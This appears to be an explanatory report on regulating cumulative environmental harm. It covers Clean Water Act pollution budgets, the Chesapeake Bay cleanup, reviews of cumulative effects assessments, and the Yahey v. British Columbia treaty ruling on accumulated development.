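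The survey relied on officials' reports, and meeting a pollution target does not prove that the water has recovered. A study of 63 TMDLs in Ohio and West Virginia, which the EPA funded and GAO describes, looked at water quality more directly. Some work had begun in 29 of the watersheds. Water quality had improved somewhat in 12 and recovered fully in 2. For 18 of the TMDLs, officials did not know whether any work had begun.

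These results do not show how much of the improvement the TMDLs caused, since some waters might have improved without them. To estimate the TMDLs' effect, researchers would have to compare similar waters with and without TMDLs and know where farmers had carried out conservation projects. A 2008 law restricted what the Department of Agriculture could disclose about the farms it paid for conservation work, so the EPA often could not tell which streams the work was supposed to help.

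The EPA estimated that at past rates of funding and restoration, it would take more than 1,000 years to restore all the waters that diffuse pollution had impaired. GAO suggested that Congress reconsider the voluntary approach, but later reported that Congress had done nothing by April 2017. GAO also recommended stronger TMDL regulations. As of December 2023, the EPA maintained that it lacked the authority to issue them, which GAO disputes.

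### The Chesapeake Bay

The largest TMDL the EPA has developed covers the Chesapeake Bay, whose watershed includes parts of six states and all of Washington, DC. Nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae there, and when the algae rot, they use up oxygen that fish and crabs need. Sediment smothers oyster reefs and blocks the light that underwater plants depend on.

States and the EPA had tried voluntary agreements in 1983, 1987 and 2000. In 2010, at the states' request, the EPA set yearly limits for the whole watershed. In pounds, they were 185.9 million for nitrogen, 12.5 million for phosphorus and 6.45 billion for sediment. EPA (2010) calculated that meeting them required cutting nitrogen by 25%, phosphorus by 24% and sediment by 20%. The states were supposed to have all the necessary measures in place by 2025, though the water could take longer to recover.

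EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* (2010) divided the limits among 92 segments of the Bay and its tidal rivers and gave individual allocations to 478 large permitted dischargers. Each state then wrote a plan for meeting its share. The EPA warned that if a state fell behind, the agency could respond with measures such as tighter limits on permitted sources.

The American Farm Bureau Federation, other farming groups and home builders sued over the division. They argued that a "total" load meant a single number, so the EPA had no power to divide it between kinds of sources, set deadlines or demand assurances from states. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected these arguments in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2015). Judge Thomas Ambro reasoned that a total can be a sum of parts, and that the EPA's reading served the Act's purpose of cleaning up the water.

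The Farm Bureau had good reason to fight over the division as well as the total. If the EPA had published only a total, states could have met it by demanding more from sewage plants, or missed it without anyone being able to tell whose cuts had fallen short. Ambro listed sewage plants and cities among the plan's likely winners, and farming counties among the losers. But the ruling did not give the EPA power to issue permits for ordinary farm runoff, and states still decided how to reach the farms' share.

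Ambro also relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024 but said that this alone did not overturn earlier rulings based on it. The Bay ruling therefore stands, although the EPA might find a similar plan elsewhere harder to defend.

### How much of the Bay's target the states achieved

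The partnership running the cleanup acknowledged in 2022 that it would miss the deadline, according to ChesapeakeProgress' *Watershed Implementation Plans*. The results for 2025 come from the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals*. The program's current model estimates loads differently from the one used in 2010, so the goals below cannot be compared with the original limits.

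| Pollutant | 2009 load | 2025 load | Goal | Share of required cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, million pounds | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
| Phosphorus, million pounds | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment, billion pounds | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

Upgrades to sewage plants produced 64% of the nitrogen reductions and 61% of the phosphorus reductions since 2009. Sediment fell by a much smaller percentage, and farms contributed 43% of that cut. Between 2020 and 2025, farms and other diffuse sources made the largest cuts in nitrogen and phosphorus, which may mean farm programmes are improving or cities have finished most of the cheaper upgrades. The remaining 33 million pounds of nitrogen cuts will have to come largely from diffuse sources.

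Progress also differed between states. The EPA estimated that Pennsylvania supplied 44% of the nitrogen reaching the Bay in 2009 and Maryland supplied 20%. Maryland has since achieved 99% of its nitrogen goal. Pennsylvania has many farms but no shoreline on the Bay, so its farmers bear the cost of reductions that partly benefit people downstream. Pennsylvania's governor claims that the state cut ten times as much nitrogen in the past five years as in the previous decade.

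In 2023 the EPA settled a lawsuit in which other Bay states and environmental groups had accused it of accepting an inadequate plan from Pennsylvania. The EPA agreed to report every six months on its checks of permitted sources, but these checks do not cover farms without permits.

The 2025 figures are partly forecasts. Sewage plants report what they discharge, but for most farms the model estimates pollution reductions from practices that states report, such as planting trees or fencing streams. If a line of trees removes less nitrogen than the model assumes, the estimate will overstate the reduction.

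University of Maryland scientists scored the Chesapeake Bay's health at 56% in 2025, the best in four decades of data, according to WVTF's *Chesapeake Bay earns its best grade ever on annual report card* (2026). Oxygen, nitrogen and phosphorus levels had improved the most, but water clarity and algae measurements were still getting worse. The year was fairly dry, so less pollution washed off the land. But the programme manager attributed the long-term improvement partly to the cleanup, because the improvement had continued through wet and dry years despite population growth.

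In December 2025 the partners approved a revised agreement. They will keep the existing pollution targets until 2030, replace them with targets based on newer models and data, and try to meet those by 2040. If nitrogen kept falling at its average rate since 2009, about 2.8 million pounds a year, it would reach the current goal around 2037. Progress may be slower, because sewage plants made most of the early cuts and cannot repeat them. The agreements from 1987, 2000 and 2014 all fell short of their central goal, according to The BayNet's *Chesapeake Bay leaders approve cleanup plan they call achievable*.

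In September 2026 President Trump revoked a 2009 executive order that coordinated federal work on the Chesapeake Bay. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation, an environmental group, said this put decades of progress at risk (CBS News, *Trump administration repeals order coordinating Chesapeake Bay cleanup and restoration*). A former EPA official expected little to change, because Congress authorizes and funds the partnership separately (WVTF, *Trump repeals 17-year-old order that boosted Chesapeake Bay restoration*, 2026). And the TMDL rests on the Clean Water Act, which a president cannot repeal by order.

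### New discharges into waters that already fail

A cleanup may take decades, and meanwhile towns and companies ask to add more pollution. Courts have disagreed about when regulators may allow it.

*Arkansas v. Oklahoma* (1992) concerned a new sewage plant in Fayetteville, Arkansas. Part of its treated sewage would enter the Illinois River and cross into Oklahoma about 39 miles downstream of the plant. Oklahoma's standards prohibited any degradation of that stretch of the river, and an appeals court found that the stretch already violated them. The EPA had issued the plant a permit because its evidence indicated that the discharge would cause no detectable violation of those standards.

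The appeals court overturned the permit, reasoning that the plant would contribute to an existing violation even if nobody could measure the contribution. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Stevens found nothing in the Clean Water Act that banned all new discharges into waters that failed their standards. He warned that a ban could block new plants that would improve conditions, for example by replacing older and dirtier ones. He also noted that the Act had other ways to deal with existing pollution, including the duty to write TMDLs.

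The EPA's test of a detectable change has the same weakness as the *de minimis* exemptions in air law, because many undetectable additions can together cause a measurable change. The Court's answer works only if someone else controls the total, but in 1992 the TMDL programme that was supposed to do this barely existed.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, was stricter in *Friends of Pinto Creek v. EPA* (2007). The Carlota Copper Company wanted to open a mine in Arizona that would discharge copper into Pinto Creek, which already contained too much of it. The company offered to clean up part of an abandoned mine upstream, and the EPA expected this to remove more copper than the new mine would add. The agency had also written a TMDL for the creek.

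An EPA regulation bars permits for new sources that would "cause or contribute to" a violation of water quality standards. If a failing water has a TMDL, a new source must show that the budget still has room for its discharge and that existing dischargers are on schedules designed to bring the water into compliance. The court found that Carlota had not shown this. The TMDL described how the creek could meet its standard if every source kept to its allocation, but there was no adequate plan to make the sources comply.

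In the river example, the state set aside 5 pounds for future sources, but the farms missed their target, so the river receives 110 pounds instead of its limit of 100. Under the *Pinto Creek* ruling, a new factory could use the 5 pounds only once there was a credible schedule for bringing the river into compliance. If tighter limits on permitted sources could not achieve that, the schedule would have to cover diffuse sources too.

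The two rulings are compatible in principle. *Arkansas* rejected a complete ban on new discharges into polluted water, and the *Pinto Creek* court allowed them under a plan to clean up the water. Carlota would also have discharged directly into the polluted creek, whereas Fayetteville's sewage traveled 39 miles before reaching Oklahoma. But a regulator following *Arkansas* can focus on the effect of one discharge, while under *Pinto Creek* the permit depends on what other polluters will do.

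That stricter rule could increase pollution. The court refused to accept the cleanup of the old mine as a substitute for a plan, even though a comparable offset is the normal way to get a permit where the air is dirty. If the company then abandoned the project, it would have no reason to clean up the old mine, and the creek could end up with more copper than if the court had accepted the cleanup.

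The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted an offset in a similar dispute the same year. The towns of Annandale and Maple Lake wanted a joint sewage plant that would add about 2,200 pounds of phosphorus a year upstream of a lake that failed its standards. A state agency approved the plant because an upgraded plant in another town would remove about 53,500 pounds. The court found "cause or contribute" ambiguous and deferred to the agency's view that the new plant would not contribute to the violation if total phosphorus fell.

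## How well have cumulative effects assessments worked in practice?

A pollution budget works only for something that regulators can measure and add up, such as phosphorus. For harms such as the gradual loss of a forest or growing noise around a whale population, most countries rely on a cumulative effects assessment, the part of a project's environmental study that also considers other projects. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the laws of 195 countries and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 national laws. According to *Trends, issues and insights in cumulative effects assessment*, Brazil has required these assessments since 1986, Mexico since 1988 and New Zealand since 1991.

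To find out how well agencies and developers carry out these duties, researchers have mostly collected finished assessments and checked what they contain.

### What reviewers found in the documents

*Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (Burris, Knox and colleagues, 1997) reviewed 30 environmental assessments for a variety of projects in the United States. Only 14 mentioned cumulative impacts, and those usually discussed them in general terms, without specifying the area, period or method of analysis. When an assessment ignores cumulative effects and ends in a finding of no significant impact, the agency may never study those effects.

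EISs were somewhat better. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements*, a University of Oklahoma study, reviewed 33 of them and found that agencies had improved since 1990 but were still inconsistent. It recommended that agencies define the area and period studied for each resource, describe their methods, and give reasons whenever they dismissed a cumulative impact as not significant.

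Canada made cumulative effects a compulsory part of federal assessments in 1995. *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) describes a 2001 review of 12 Canadian assessments, in which Baxter, Ross and Spaling found that assessors chose the scope of their studies poorly, did weak analysis and follow-up, and used methods too similar to those of a single-project study.

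Duinker and Greig went further and argued that current practice did more harm than good, because the public might believe that someone was managing cumulative effects when no one was. They based this on about two decades of research, teaching and consulting rather than a formal review, and they gave few examples. Their article is therefore more useful for explaining why assessments fail than for estimating how often they do.

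The broadest count comes from *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), which covers 68 impact statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The researchers generally took the ten most recent statements from each place, and most of the assessments began between 2012 and 2015. Nine people collected the data, after practising on the same statement to check that they recorded things in similar ways.

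The median statement predicted two significant impacts from the project itself and no significant cumulative impacts. The researchers also recorded how each statement dealt with the way impacts combine.

| Treatment of combined impacts | Share of the 68 statements |
|---|---|
| Considered whether impacts might strengthen or weaken one another | 4% |
| Considered only simple addition | 15% |
| Described a method, but not how impacts combine | 53% |
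| Reported results without explaining the method | 28% |

So about four in five statements reached conclusions about cumulative impacts without explaining how they had combined them.

Other studies have looked at particular industries and species, especially at sea. *Obligations and aspirations* evaluated assessments for what were then the world's largest offshore wind farms, in UK waters, and concluded that practice at the time did not give officials the information they needed to manage cumulative effects. In 2022, *Same Space, Different Standards* reviewed assessments for marine mammals, which may encounter several sources of disturbance at once or one after another. Judging the combined effect requires knowing, among other things, how much disturbance the animals can tolerate.

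Practitioners also acknowledge that cumulative effects are difficult to assess. In IEMA's *Demystifying Cumulative Effects* (2020), a collection by British assessment professionals, guest editor Andy Mitchell wrote that uncertainty remained despite growing guidance.

### Starting from a damaged baseline

Duinker and Greig give a hypothetical example of a stream whose fish are safe if at least 30% of its normal flow remains in dry periods. One project would take 40% of the flow and another 35%. Either could proceed alone without harming the fish, but together they would leave only 25%. An assessor who studied each project separately would approve both.

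The assessor could make the same mistake by treating the stream's reduced flow as normal. After the first project, 60% of the original flow remains. The second project would take 58% of that, which also looks safe if the assessor applies the 70% limit to the reduced flow.

Present conditions are sometimes the right baseline. Duinker and Greig point out that the correct way to calculate a project's own impact is to compare a future with the project to a future without it, and both futures have to start from the present. The mistake is to assume that present conditions are therefore acceptable. In the stream example, the second project's own impact is 35% of the original flow, but the fish can spare only another 30%.

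One more project may do more damage in an area that is already badly degraded. Noble (2015) notes in *Towards Meaningful Cumulative Effects Assessment* that each additional disturbance in a region can do a lot of further harm to the environment. Nelson and Shirley cite court rulings that, for this reason, treat a fairly small addition to an already degraded environment as cumulatively significant. A Canadian study of significance limits found that some assessors have instead used existing degradation to argue that a further addition is not significant.

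### Choosing the area and the period

Suppose a mine would clear 5 square kilometres of caribou habitat. That is 10% of the habitat if the assessor studies the surrounding 50 square kilometres, but 0.1% if the assessor studies 5,000. The smaller area makes the mine look more damaging, but it may leave out a road and a second mine that affect the same herd. The larger area may include land that the herd never uses.

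*Review of cumulative effects management concept* (2021), an appendix to a Canadian government tender, warns that the choice of what area and period to study can profoundly affect the results. A narrow study is simpler but may miss effects that are more distant or take longer to appear. An obvious solution is to match the study area to the range of the animals being assessed. In every jurisdiction they examined, Singh and colleagues found environmental impact statements that did not do this, but they could not say how many, because the statements often did not identify which population they covered.

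The researchers could check the choice of period more precisely for acid mine drainage, the acidic water that can flow from exposed rock, because published research has found effects decades to centuries after a mine closes. Of the nine mining statements at risk of this problem, only one, from British Columbia, looked that far ahead. Most stopped between zero and four years after closure.

The plans for all nine mines included measures to prevent or treat the acid. These might work, but later research suggests that such measures often fail without maintenance. If an old mine is still polluting a river in 40 years, a company planning a new project there may find no warning of the pollution in the old mine's statement.

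### Listing other projects without combining their effects

Many assessors defined cumulative impacts as places where the areas disturbed by different projects overlapped on a map. This can miss projects that affect the same animals in different places, such as a port and a wind farm 50 kilometres apart that both disturb passing whales. Only 3% of the statements that Singh and colleagues read traced how particular activities combined to affect an animal or another part of the environment, for example by considering tanker traffic together with underwater noise from nearby energy projects.

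Duinker and Greig blame part of the problem on the usual layout of the documents. Assessors study the project first and then add a short chapter on cumulative effects. For example, a proposed power plant on a river might kill some fish at its water intake and warm the water downstream. The same fish also face pollution from upstream and heavy fishing. Warmer water may make the pollution more deadly, so adding up separate estimates of each effect may give the wrong total.

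Duinker and Greig therefore wanted assessors to treat every effect as cumulative from the start. The Oklahoma researchers had recommended a separate section on cumulative impacts, which at least helps readers notice when the analysis is missing. FERC dropped the separate section in 2026, but this would meet Duinker and Greig's objection only if the agency considered other projects throughout the rest of the study.

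The FAA's assessment of the new airport near Zion National Park had two of these failures: its baseline already included most of the future growth, and it omitted other airports' flights. It estimated that traffic would increase by about 2%. Total traffic would rise by about 14% by 2018 if one starts from the 31 daily flights that St. George already had over the park and adds about 250 from other airports, assuming those stay constant. Most of that increase would have happened without the new airport, so the 14% figure overstates the project's own effect, but it is closer to the change that visitors would hear.

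### Finding "no significant effect" without a limit

An assessor who adds up the effects correctly still needs a limit to compare the total with. In 69% of the statements in the international sample, the assessors did not clearly explain how they defined significance. Some used numerical limits for a few impacts, but in every statement they relied on professional judgement for most or all of their conclusions. Horvath, a practitioner who gave a conference talk on the subject, was surprised at how many colleagues did not explain how they had determined significance.

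Even when a limit is stated, assessors may not treat exceeding it as significant. *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) examined ten recent assessments from British Columbia. The assessors had used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the parts of the environment they evaluated. Whenever a project was expected to exceed a threshold, they found a reason to call the impact not significant. They argued that the impact was small or temporary, that the model was uncertain, that a weaker threshold was more appropriate, or that the area had already exceeded the threshold before the project.

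That last argument makes existing damage a reason to allow more. In the stream example, it would mean that no further withdrawal could be significant once the flow had fallen below 30%.

One of the ten assessments was for the Northern Gateway pipeline. Jackie Lerner and Kai Chan, two of the researchers, suggested in UBC's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back* that the results may reflect a conflict of interest, because developers usually hire the consultants who write the assessments. They proposed that regulators choose the consultants while developers still pay them. But the study did not compare consultants hired in different ways, so it cannot show how much this reform would change.

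Hegmann (2019) criticized the study in a paper that reuses its title, *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*. Hegmann defines an impact assessment as a document that meets a regulator's information requirements. On that definition, it may be unfair to judge the document like a scientific paper, since officials can reject its conclusions. Lerner answers that governments usually reach the same conclusion as the assessment. The British Columbia study and the international one are not fully independent evidence, because all nine researchers behind the first also worked on the second, which included ten statements from the same province.

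Sometimes a threshold is missing because nobody could determine it, rather than because someone is avoiding an unwelcome answer. Duinker and Greig note that ecological thresholds are hard and sometimes impossible to determine in advance. The North Atlantic cod fishery, for example, collapsed into a state from which it has struggled to recover. Without good evidence, assessors often ask local people what they would accept. That may be reasonable for effects on a view or a tradition, but it can't establish how many cod a fishery needs to survive.

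Promised mitigation can also bring an impact below the limit. In 19% of the statements in the international sample, assessors judged significance both before and after mitigation. They identified 447 significant impacts that had mitigation measures and decided that the measures made 425 (95%) of them insignificant. Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how well its measures would work and how uncertain that estimate was. Typically 5–11% of the measures had vague wording such as "where feasible", so a reader could not tell whether the developer had to carry them out.

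### What a developer cannot know or control

A developer knows its own site well but not its competitors' plans. Duinker and Greig cite the proposed Cheviot Mine in Alberta, where assessors apparently could not obtain other companies' development plans and did not want to invent the details. Environmental groups later won a court challenge over how federal officials had handled cumulative effects.

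Duinker and Greig would require developers to share their plans. Where those plans are uncertain, assessors would study several possible futures instead of trying to predict the most likely one. In the stream example, an assessor could test one future in which no other project goes ahead, one with a second withdrawal of 35%, and one with a long drought.

Companies are also unlikely to provide some of the information. Nelson points out that a company rarely reports its own illegal pollution, and that many small or diffuse activities have no permit that would require anyone to keep records. Governments usually have to collect these data, sometimes with help from volunteers. She argues that the law should create the information needed to manage cumulative problems instead of relying on whatever is available.

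Even a developer with perfect information could not control what other people do. None of the 68 statements proposed additional mitigation for cumulative impacts. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers can carry out mitigation only on land they own or lease. In the Cabinet Mountains, the Forest Service could close public roads or cancel timber sales, which a mining company cannot do.

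Developers also have little reason to try to assess cumulative effects. Many care about the environment, as Duinker and Greig acknowledge, but their main aim is to get the project approved at a reasonable cost. A company may reasonably object to paying for a study of a mine that somebody else might build in ten years.

### Is the concept or the practice at fault?

Nelson and Shirley defend cumulative effects provisions, arguing that governments have not used them properly. They think the provisions can force officials to disclose choices that an ordinary assessment hides, such as whether to compare a river's current condition with its condition last year or before colonization, and can reveal harmful activities that the law does not control. In Australia, an ordinary assessment of a coal mine in the habitat of an endangered finch drew attention to years of land clearing that other laws had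 failed to stop. Nelson and Shirley think a cumulative assessment would reveal such activities more reliably.

The document reviews partly support this defence. The British Columbian mine shows that an assessor can look far enough ahead. In five of the seven New Zealand statements, Maori teams identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the impacts on them, so the people affected directly influenced what counted as significant. Many of the other failures have fairly simple remedies. Singh and colleagues recommend that assessors justify their boundaries and count mitigation only if it has worked in similar conditions. They also want regulators to have enough staff to check the work and to audit whether past predictions came true.

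Duinker and Greig agree that assessors could do much better work on individual projects, but they consider the project the wrong unit for studying cumulative effects. Their strongest argument is about power. A mining company might learn from better modelling that a caribou herd is close to collapse, but it still cannot decide how many other mines to allow in the herd's range. The government can decide this, although it may choose not to.

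The reviews cannot resolve the disagreement because most of them grade documents and do not track what happened to the caribou or the river. A project may be harmless even if its assessment is badly written, and a thorough assessment may make a confident prediction that turns out to be wrong. Companies may also have abandoned or redesigned their worst projects before writing a statement, which could explain the low number of significant impacts in the international sample. Singh and colleagues recognize this possibility but argue that the weak methods they found could also bias the results.

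When the data were collected, governments had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4%, and were still considering the rest. These figures do not show how many approvals were mistakes, or how many projects changed because of an assessment. To find out, researchers would have to compare the assessments' predictions with measurements made years later, ideally in similar regions with different kinds of assessment. Courts occasionally hear evidence of that kind, as a Canadian court did in *Yahey v. British Columbia*, a treaty case about the accumulated effects of development.

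### Has regional assessment done better?

Governments can also study cumulative effects before any company proposes a project. A regional assessment estimates how much development an area such as a river basin can support. A strategic assessment examines a government plan or programme, such as a county's plan for where to allow new housing. Both can compare combinations of projects, so if an assessment shows that three mines would be too many, officials can choose which two to allow.

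Duinker and Greig would make governments responsible for regional assessments and exempt most small projects from doing their own. Companies would repay part of the cost when they used the results. Large projects would still need an individual study, but it could draw on the regional one for data and limits. Developers on the same river would also avoid paying for duplicate studies of its fish.

There is less evidence that regional or strategic assessments work better in practice. *Cumulative effects in SEA of spatial plans* (2012) examined 20 strategic assessments of regional and local plans, ten from Italy and ten from England, and surveyed the 12 experts who had recommended them as examples of good practice. Only five reports dealt explicitly with cumulative effects, four of them English. Few identified other future projects or policies that could add to a plan's effects. The experts attributed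 this to uncertainty about whether those projects and policies would go ahead, which is also a common difficulty for project assessors.

Because the experts chose good examples, ordinary reports may well have been worse. The sample was small and the research is now old. But the results suggest one advantage of assessing effects at a regional level. Only three reports proposed measures to manage cumulative effects, and all three were regional. They proposed measures that a developer with one housing estate could not have carried out, such as concentrating new buildings in fewer places and putting parking near public transport, so that many separate developments would not each add more traffic.

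Regional planning also depends on political support that may not last. England abolished its regional plans in 2010, soon after the researchers studied them. Planners developed a framework for managing cumulative effects on the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive area in Ontario, but Duinker and Greig report that nobody put it into practice.

The technical difficulties remain too. A study of methods for assessing cumulative effects in marine plans, written for the JNCC, which advises the UK government on nature conservation, found that meaningful assessment was still a challenge because of conceptual, scientific and political uncertainties. Planners may know no more than a wind farm's consultants about how much noise a porpoise population can tolerate, but they are better placed to fund the research and to limit the number of wind farms in the meantime.

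## What followed when a Canadian court ruled on a century of accumulated development?

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the province had broken a treaty by allowing too much development in total. She did not have to trace the breach to any one project. Her 512-page decision followed 160 days of hearings about what had happened to the land itself, whereas most researchers who study cumulative effects assessments evaluate the written assessments.

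### The treaty and the territory

In June 1899, commissioners for the Crown (the Canadian state) and leaders of several Indigenous peoples signed Treaty 8 at Lesser Slave Lake. The treaty covers about 840,000 square kilometres of western Canada, an area larger than France. The ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations, a mainly Dane-zaa community in north-east British Columbia, joined it in 1900.

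The Indigenous signatories kept the right to hunt, trap and fish throughout the area, subject to government regulations, except on land the government later took up for other uses, such as towns, mines or logging. The commissioners also promised orally that people would be as free to hunt and fish after the treaty as if they had never entered into it. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) note in a commentary on the ruling that the signatories would not have given up their title to the land without a promise to protect their way of life.

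The treaty's written text set no limit on how much land the government could take up, but the spoken promise implied one. The province did not sign the treaty but must honour it when managing land. Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982.

Blueberry's claim covered 38,000 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Switzerland. The region lies above the Montney gas basin, and the Alaska Highway opened it to industry in the 1940s. In the following decades, the province approved wells, pipelines, logging, mines, farms and hydroelectric works there. From the late 1990s, it zoned the core of the territory for intensive development.

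### Three attempts to stop development before the trial

Blueberry filed its claim in March 2015. That June it asked the court to stop the province from auctioning licences to log about 17 square kilometres, less than 0.05% of the claim area. Blueberry argued that the logging would add to damage that already threatened its rights. Justice Smith refused because he thought that dealing with the matter "on a piecemeal, project by-project basis" would not serve the public interest. He suggested that Blueberry might ask openly for a wider halt.

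In 2016, Blueberry asked the court to stop a broad range of new logging and gas development until the trial. Burke accepted that the case was serious and the harm irreparable, but in May 2017 she found the balance of convenience favoured the province. Two months earlier, another judge had dismissed a challenge to a long-term royalty agreement with gas companies because its issues could not be separated from the main claim.

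The first request was too narrow, and the second would have disrupted too much before anyone had tested the evidence. Development continued throughout. Blueberry's lawyer, Giltrow (2022), writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* that by the time the trial began in May 2019, Blueberry had been warning governments about the accumulating effects for about 20 years.

### Measuring the disturbance

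The court heard from seven Blueberry members, provincial officials, two industry representatives, and experts on history, wildlife and mapping. One central question was how much of the land had been disturbed by industry, and the answer depended heavily on how disturbance was defined.

In 2016, Blueberry gave the province an atlas based almost entirely on the province's own data. It counted roads, power lines, pipelines, logged areas, farmland and seismic lines, which are strips that companies clear to search for oil and gas. Together these covered 13% of the claim area. Animals and hunters also react to a road or a well from some distance away, so the atlas added a buffer around each disturbance. A road 10 metres wide and a kilometre long covers 1 hectare, but with a 250-metre buffer on each side it affects about 51 hectares.

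A second set of figures came from a regional study run jointly by the province and several First Nations.

| Data | Physical footprint | Within 250 metres | Within 500 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, to January 2016 | 13% | 73% | 84% |
| Joint regional data, September 2018 | – | 85% | 91% |

The increase between the two rows may overstate the pace of development. The joint data included communities, trails and recreation sites that the atlas left out, and Burke thought this might explain part of the difference. She saw no need to choose between the two sources, since both showed extensive disturbance.

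The province objected that the data exaggerated the damage. Some records showed activity that the province had authorised but companies might never have carried out. A buffer also treats every disturbance alike, although a hunter can still shoot a moose in a clearing or above an underground pipeline.

The experts' dispute over oil and gas shows how much a method can change a result. Brian Klinkenberg, Blueberry's mapping expert, divided the land into squares 5 kilometres wide and found some sign of the industry in 91% of the squares in the claim area. With this method, a single well marks 25 square kilometres as disturbed. Ann Blyth, the province's expert, used smaller squares and a different study area, and got 56%. But she too found more disturbance in the claim area than in the wider region, where she got 37.5%.

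Burke relied on the buffered figures as evidence of the state of the landscape, but she did not treat the percentages alone as proof of a breach. Provincial officials had helped build the joint data and testified that it was the best available. The province also used much of the same information to manage forests and gas permits.

### Animals and hunters

The federal government had already published a limit on total disturbance of caribou range. Its 2012 recovery strategy called for keeping at least 65% of a boreal herd's range undisturbed, which would give the herd a 60% chance of sustaining itself. Reports for provincial ministries in 2009 and 2010 suggested that, using the 250-metre buffer, 79–93% of the Chinchaga herd's range within the claim area was disturbed, leaving at most 21% undisturbed.

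The moose evidence was more mixed. In one of the units where Blueberry hunted most, a 2019 provincial survey found that moose density was 65% lower than in 2006. But the 2006 survey had used a mixture of methods, and the decline was 35% when measured against a 1998 survey with more similar methods. Moose numbers were stable or rising in some southern units, where farming may have reduced the number of predators. The province also argued that logging helps moose because young plants grow in the clearings.

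Burke accepted that limited clearing can help moose in some places. But moose also need old conifer forest for shelter in winter, and large-scale clearing removes it. Roads also bring in more hunters. She concluded that industrial and other human disturbance had probably caused the overall decline, without deciding how much each mechanism had contributed. She had too little data to reach firm conclusions about the numbers of marten and fisher, two fur-bearing animals, but thought logging had likely harmed them.

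Wayne Yahey, a Blueberry member, described returning to his family's trapline and finding it almost entirely cleared, so that he could see from one end to the other. Other members said they could no longer drink from creeks, smelled sour gas where they hunted, or travelled far from home to find moose.

The province answered with long lists of places where members had recently hunted, fished and camped. Burke thought the lists showed how hard people were trying to keep doing these things, not that development had left their rights intact. Much of the listed hunting took place outside the core of the territory or outside the claim area. When the chief testified that industry had ended the peaceful use of 80% of his family's trapline, the province pointed out that 20% remained.

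### A new test for breaking the treaty

The province based that reply on its reading of *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada*, a 2005 case about a winter road through Treaty 8 land. In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that a First Nation could have a claim for breach of the treaty if "no meaningful right to hunt" remained over its traditional territories. The court repeated the idea in 2014, and the province argued that this was the test for a breach.

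The province had a serious argument because Treaty 8 expressly allows the Crown to take up land. That power would be almost useless if any interference with hunting breached the treaty, and the Supreme Court had rejected that reading in *Mikisew*.

In *Yahey v. British Columbia*, the Supreme Court of British Columbia took a position between these extremes. Burke asked whether development had "significantly or meaningfully diminished" Blueberry's rights. She considered those rights as part of the community's whole way of life. Suppose a community hunts in ten valleys, and the province approves logging in one valley after another. On the strictest reading of the province's test, the community would have no claim until it could no longer meaningfully hunt in any of them. Under Burke's test, it might win after the sixth valley was logged, if the remaining four could not support its seasonal round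 of hunting and trapping.

Burke gave several reasons for rejecting the province's test. *Mikisew* had concerned the Crown's duty to consult First Nations before taking up land, so the court had not needed to define a breach. Earlier cases had used phrases such as "meaningful diminution" of a right. And a court that had to wait until a right was gone could do little to restore it. The province denied that its test required a total loss, but Burke thought its argument easily led to that requirement.

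Under this test, a court also did not need to find that any single permit had breached the treaty. Earlier cases had usually concerned a single project or regulation. Burke read the phrase "if the time comes" in *Mikisew* as referring to a tipping point, which a court can identify only by counting past development. Judges in Alberta had reasoned similarly in litigation over the Fort McKay First Nation, and one wrote in 2020 that the treaty promise was "easy to fulfill initially but difficult to keep as time goes on". But *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard* (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021) describes Burke's ruling as the first to hold that the cumulative effects of multiple projects could breach a treaty.

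*Mikisew* had also dealt with the choice of area, which can make a project look trivial in an environmental assessment. Alberta had argued that the road would take up only 23 of the treaty area's 840,000 square kilometres. The Supreme Court replied that 23 square kilometres is serious if it includes someone's hunting ground or trapline. The relevant area was each First Nation's own territory, not the whole treaty area. Blueberry's case therefore depended on its 38,000 square kilometres, and particularly on the core where its members had hunted most.

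The test has no numerical limit. Burke found that Blueberry had passed the tipping point, but did not specify when, or at what percentage of disturbance. A number would have been hard to defend, because the outcome depends on which forest remains and whether people can reach it. But an official considering the next well cannot use her test to calculate whether to approve it.

### Why the permit system failed

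The province argued that it already protected treaty rights through consultation, wildlife programmes and its rules for forestry and gas. Officials consulted First Nations about proposed projects and looked for ways to reduce the harm. Burke agreed that consultation could help prevent breaches, but only if it could deal with concerns about the combined effect of many projects.

She found that it could not. The ministry that sold oil and gas rights did not think the sales themselves affected treaty rights, and it was disconnected from the commission that issued permits for the wells. No one at either stage had to decide how much development the territory could bear.

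The province had also been developing a framework for cumulative effects. Burke found that the framework lacked thresholds, created no new legal requirements and had produced too few assessments. Officials kept wide discretion, with no enforceable directions on how to protect treaty rights when using it.

Lack of information explains only part of the failure. Different departments held their data separately, so a person counting roads could miss some and count others twice. But in January 2003, consultants had written a study of cumulative effects on Blueberry for the province's Oil and Gas Commission. When Blueberry sent the 2016 atlas, the province acknowledged receiving it and remarked on the work involved, but did not otherwise respond outside the lawsuit. Burke concluded that the province had known of Blueberry's concerns for at least a decade.

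Canadian governments can lawfully infringe a treaty right if they prove the infringement was justified. The province did not argue justification at trial. It said the parties should first have a chance to negotiate or present more evidence, but Burke held that the province had known the issue would arise and had missed its opportunity.

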